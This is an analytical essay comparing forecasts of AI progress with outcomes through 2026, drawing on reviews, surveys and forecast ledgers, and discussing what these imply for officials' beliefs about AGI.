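The most useful comparison of forecasts with results is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much. What they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

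The table combines some of Todd's cases with results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| What people forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
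| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most of an expert panel | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
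| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | The same respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | The same respondents | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

Even a well-informed forecast of AI's scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, was far too low. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it scored 94%, which was 62 points above his forecast for the end of that year and close to his figure for 2030.

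Todd blames two mistakes. He often guessed halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He also treated every percentage point as an equal step, although moving from 2% to 4% on such a test is about as big an advance as moving from 10% to 20%.

A common way to allow for this is to work with odds. The best FrontierMath score was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, when Epoch AI's partners began their survey around the start of 2025. By the end of the year it was 40.7%, or about 2 to 3, so the odds had risen roughly 34-fold. Another 34-fold rise would have taken the score to 96% by the end of 2026. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% soon after the survey began. Measured from there, the odds only about doubled in 2025, and the same method gives 60% for 2026. Both results are far above 32%, but they differ by 36 points solely because they use different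 starting points.

The 421 people who took that survey did much better, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, so they are an exception to Todd's "almost everyone", at least on test scores. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected them later. An accurate forecast of next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that a person's date for AGI is right.

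The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

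Todd's record is one writer's selection of forecasts, and it leans towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI has improved especially fast. A record based on nursing or diplomacy might look very different, but hardly anyone made forecasts about those fields that are precise enough to score.

### Company leaders against their own deadlines

Company leaders' forecasts look worse when judged only by whether they came true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions and publishes the rule for grading each one. By August 2026 it had settled five, and one had come true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The failures included one forecast each from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

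Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was the clearest failure. GPT-5, released that year, scored zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues for storing new long-term memories, which nearly every adult can do. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 but did not specify whose code. Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and someone could defend that by pointing to the programming agents companies were already using.

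The ledger's results and Todd's assessment conflict less than they seem to. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. The ledger also covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably the most extreme, and its five results are too few to give a reliable success rate.

The leaders' largest claims are still unresolved. Gizmodo quotes Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", and Altman's forecast that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Amodei's forecast has a year left. It may never be settled, because people will disagree about whether "almost all things" includes manual work such as plumbing.

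A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, compared trusting AI executives on AGI with trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco, and thought outside experts were a better guide. That was a sensible assumption in 2025, but an official who relied on it would have been more mistaken than one who relied on the executives. Executives have a motive to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased models, and that access seems to have mattered more than the commenter expected.

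How much better the executives did depends on whether errors are measured in years or as a proportion of the actual wait. In 2022, experts expected the Olympiad gold medal to take eight years, and superforecasters expected 13. It took about three, so the experts' estimate was nearly three times too long and the superforecasters' more than four times. An executive who predicts that something will take six months when it takes 18 is wrong by a factor of three in the other direction. That is about as bad as the experts' error in proportion, but it is an error of one year rather than five. The error in years would matter more to a ministry planning a five-year budget.

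Sceptics have also made predictions with dates. One post on the same forum is titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Nobody can settle that prediction yet, but the post's reasons can already be checked. One is that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to o3-mini had been slow and incremental, which would be hard to say of the models that followed. Another is that language models made elementary mistakes, such as having an event in 2025 cause one in 2024. The prediction could still come true for other reasons, such as AI continuing to do badly at learning on the job.

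### Researchers and forecasters who changed their minds

AI researchers began to revise their forecasts well before 2026. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, and the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for full automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The 2023 respondents already gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

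The 69-year gap between the two dates is a reason for caution, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably automate every job. Part of the gap may be the time needed to put machines to work, but some respondents probably hadn't compared the two questions. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. In 2025 a sceptic could accurately quote the researchers' later date, and a believer their earlier one.

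Surveys about danger have the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the 2023 survey's question about human extinction, to which half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that avoided this by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not their main worry. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. These results are compatible, because a person can want a slowdown out of concern for jobs or security.

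Individual forecasters have been more specific about what changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because models didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that reason because models were now solving important open problems in mathematics, and he judged that AI forecasters were close to the top human ones. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, which benefits from his new opinion. But he names the result that persuaded him, and anyone can check the competition rankings, where AI agents held five of the top ten places in August.

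Some people inside the industry had also expected too little. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of AI progress surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. If her forecasts had been unbiased, slow progress should have surprised her about as often as fast progress. If Chan's experience is typical, many employees privately expected less than their chief executives promised in public.

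These revisions are now reaching civil servants. In November 2026 Nextgov, a news site for people who work on government technology, published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), about experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The national security specialists surveyed that spring and summer expected even AGI much later, with a median date of 2032.

### Disagreements that have survived

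*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute was never mainly about technical facts. It divides the participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts. According to the paper, the two sides differ over three questions that science cannot settle.

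One question is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether people could tell. The philosopher John Searle held that the mind depends on biology, and no theorem a machine proves would refute that view. The answer hardly matters to a minister, because a system can break into a computer network without being truly intelligent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that where nobody can clearly define a good outcome, AI has to learn by copying people, so it won't outperform them. This applies to work such as management and design, where AI's record is much less clear than in mathematics. AI's results in mathematics don't disprove the argument, because a proof is either valid or not, which makes a good outcome easy to define.

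Fisher and Severini next ask how far into the future a trend can reasonably be extended. Forecasters have been badly wrong both in expecting growth to continue and in expecting it to level off. Starting from the growth of coal extraction, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. The fast trend in AI has held since 2024, a short time on which to base a forecast for 2035.

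The last question is whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. Transformationalists expect each advance to make the next one easier, while many economists expect bottlenecks. If AI made half the work of developing a drug ten times faster but left the other half, including clinical trials, unchanged, the project would still take 55% of the original time. Even if the first half took no time, development would be only twice as fast. AI could therefore produce spectacular results in mathematics but only modest progress in medicine. Fisher and Severini go too far in treating this question as one that evidence can't settle, because researchers will eventually be able to answer much of it using drug approvals and productivity figures.

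### Ability and its effects on society

So far, forecasts of AI's abilities have been more accurate than forecasts of rapid social change. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. Revenue is the main exception to the slow pace. Many customers find AI worth paying for, and AI companies earned about twice what even Epoch AI's enthusiastic respondents expected.

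Geoffrey Hinton's best-known wrong prediction shows why forecasts of AI's abilities should be scored separately from forecasts of its social effects. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failure because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. This judges the prediction by what happened to the profession, not by whether software reads scans better than doctors. A health ministry that had followed Hinton's advice would have regretted it even if he had been right about the software.

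The benefits that Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* are also mostly still to come. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) gives the world's progress towards 18 of them an average score of 18 out of 100, with economic growth at 5. These scores are the website's judgement rather than measurements. They also can't show that Amodei was wrong, because he expected the medical advances to take five to ten years *after* powerful AI arrived.

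In late 2025 a panel of experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer, develop new cures for cancer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Given how far experts underestimated AI in mathematics, 23% may well be too low for the parts about software and research. But one panellist told the researchers that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it", which is a reason to expect slower change in hospitals, courts and ministries.

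### Whether officials were right, and why they believed it

AI's progress since 2025 is evidence against the idea that officials simply fell for a false promise. Officials who expected very rapid progress were closer to the truth than most of the experts who might have corrected them, and even the European Commission's borrowed sentence about human reasoning proved fairly accurate. Whether those officials were right about AGI depends on how it is defined. No one can test the undated promises behind deep hype, but many promises had dates, and a good number of those came true early or only a little late.

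Officials who turned out to be right had not necessarily examined the evidence. In the earlier example of an information cascade, officials who copied one another reached the right answer about 84% of the time, and those who pooled their evidence reached it about 97% of the time. If a historian considers the two equally likely and then learns that the officials were right, the probability that they pooled their evidence rises only from 50% to 54%.

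What AI did in mathematics in 2026 can't have been anyone's reason for a belief they held in 2023, so the reasons people gave at the time are much more informative. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said of the extinction statement that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini point out that this presented a divided profession as if it agreed. Guterres was relying on other people's judgement, which is often sensible for someone in that job, and he would have done so whether or not the warnings were correct.

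Promoting a forecast can also help make it accurate. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Investors who expected AGI paid for many of the computers that trained the later models, and those models then exceeded the forecasts of people who had expected less.
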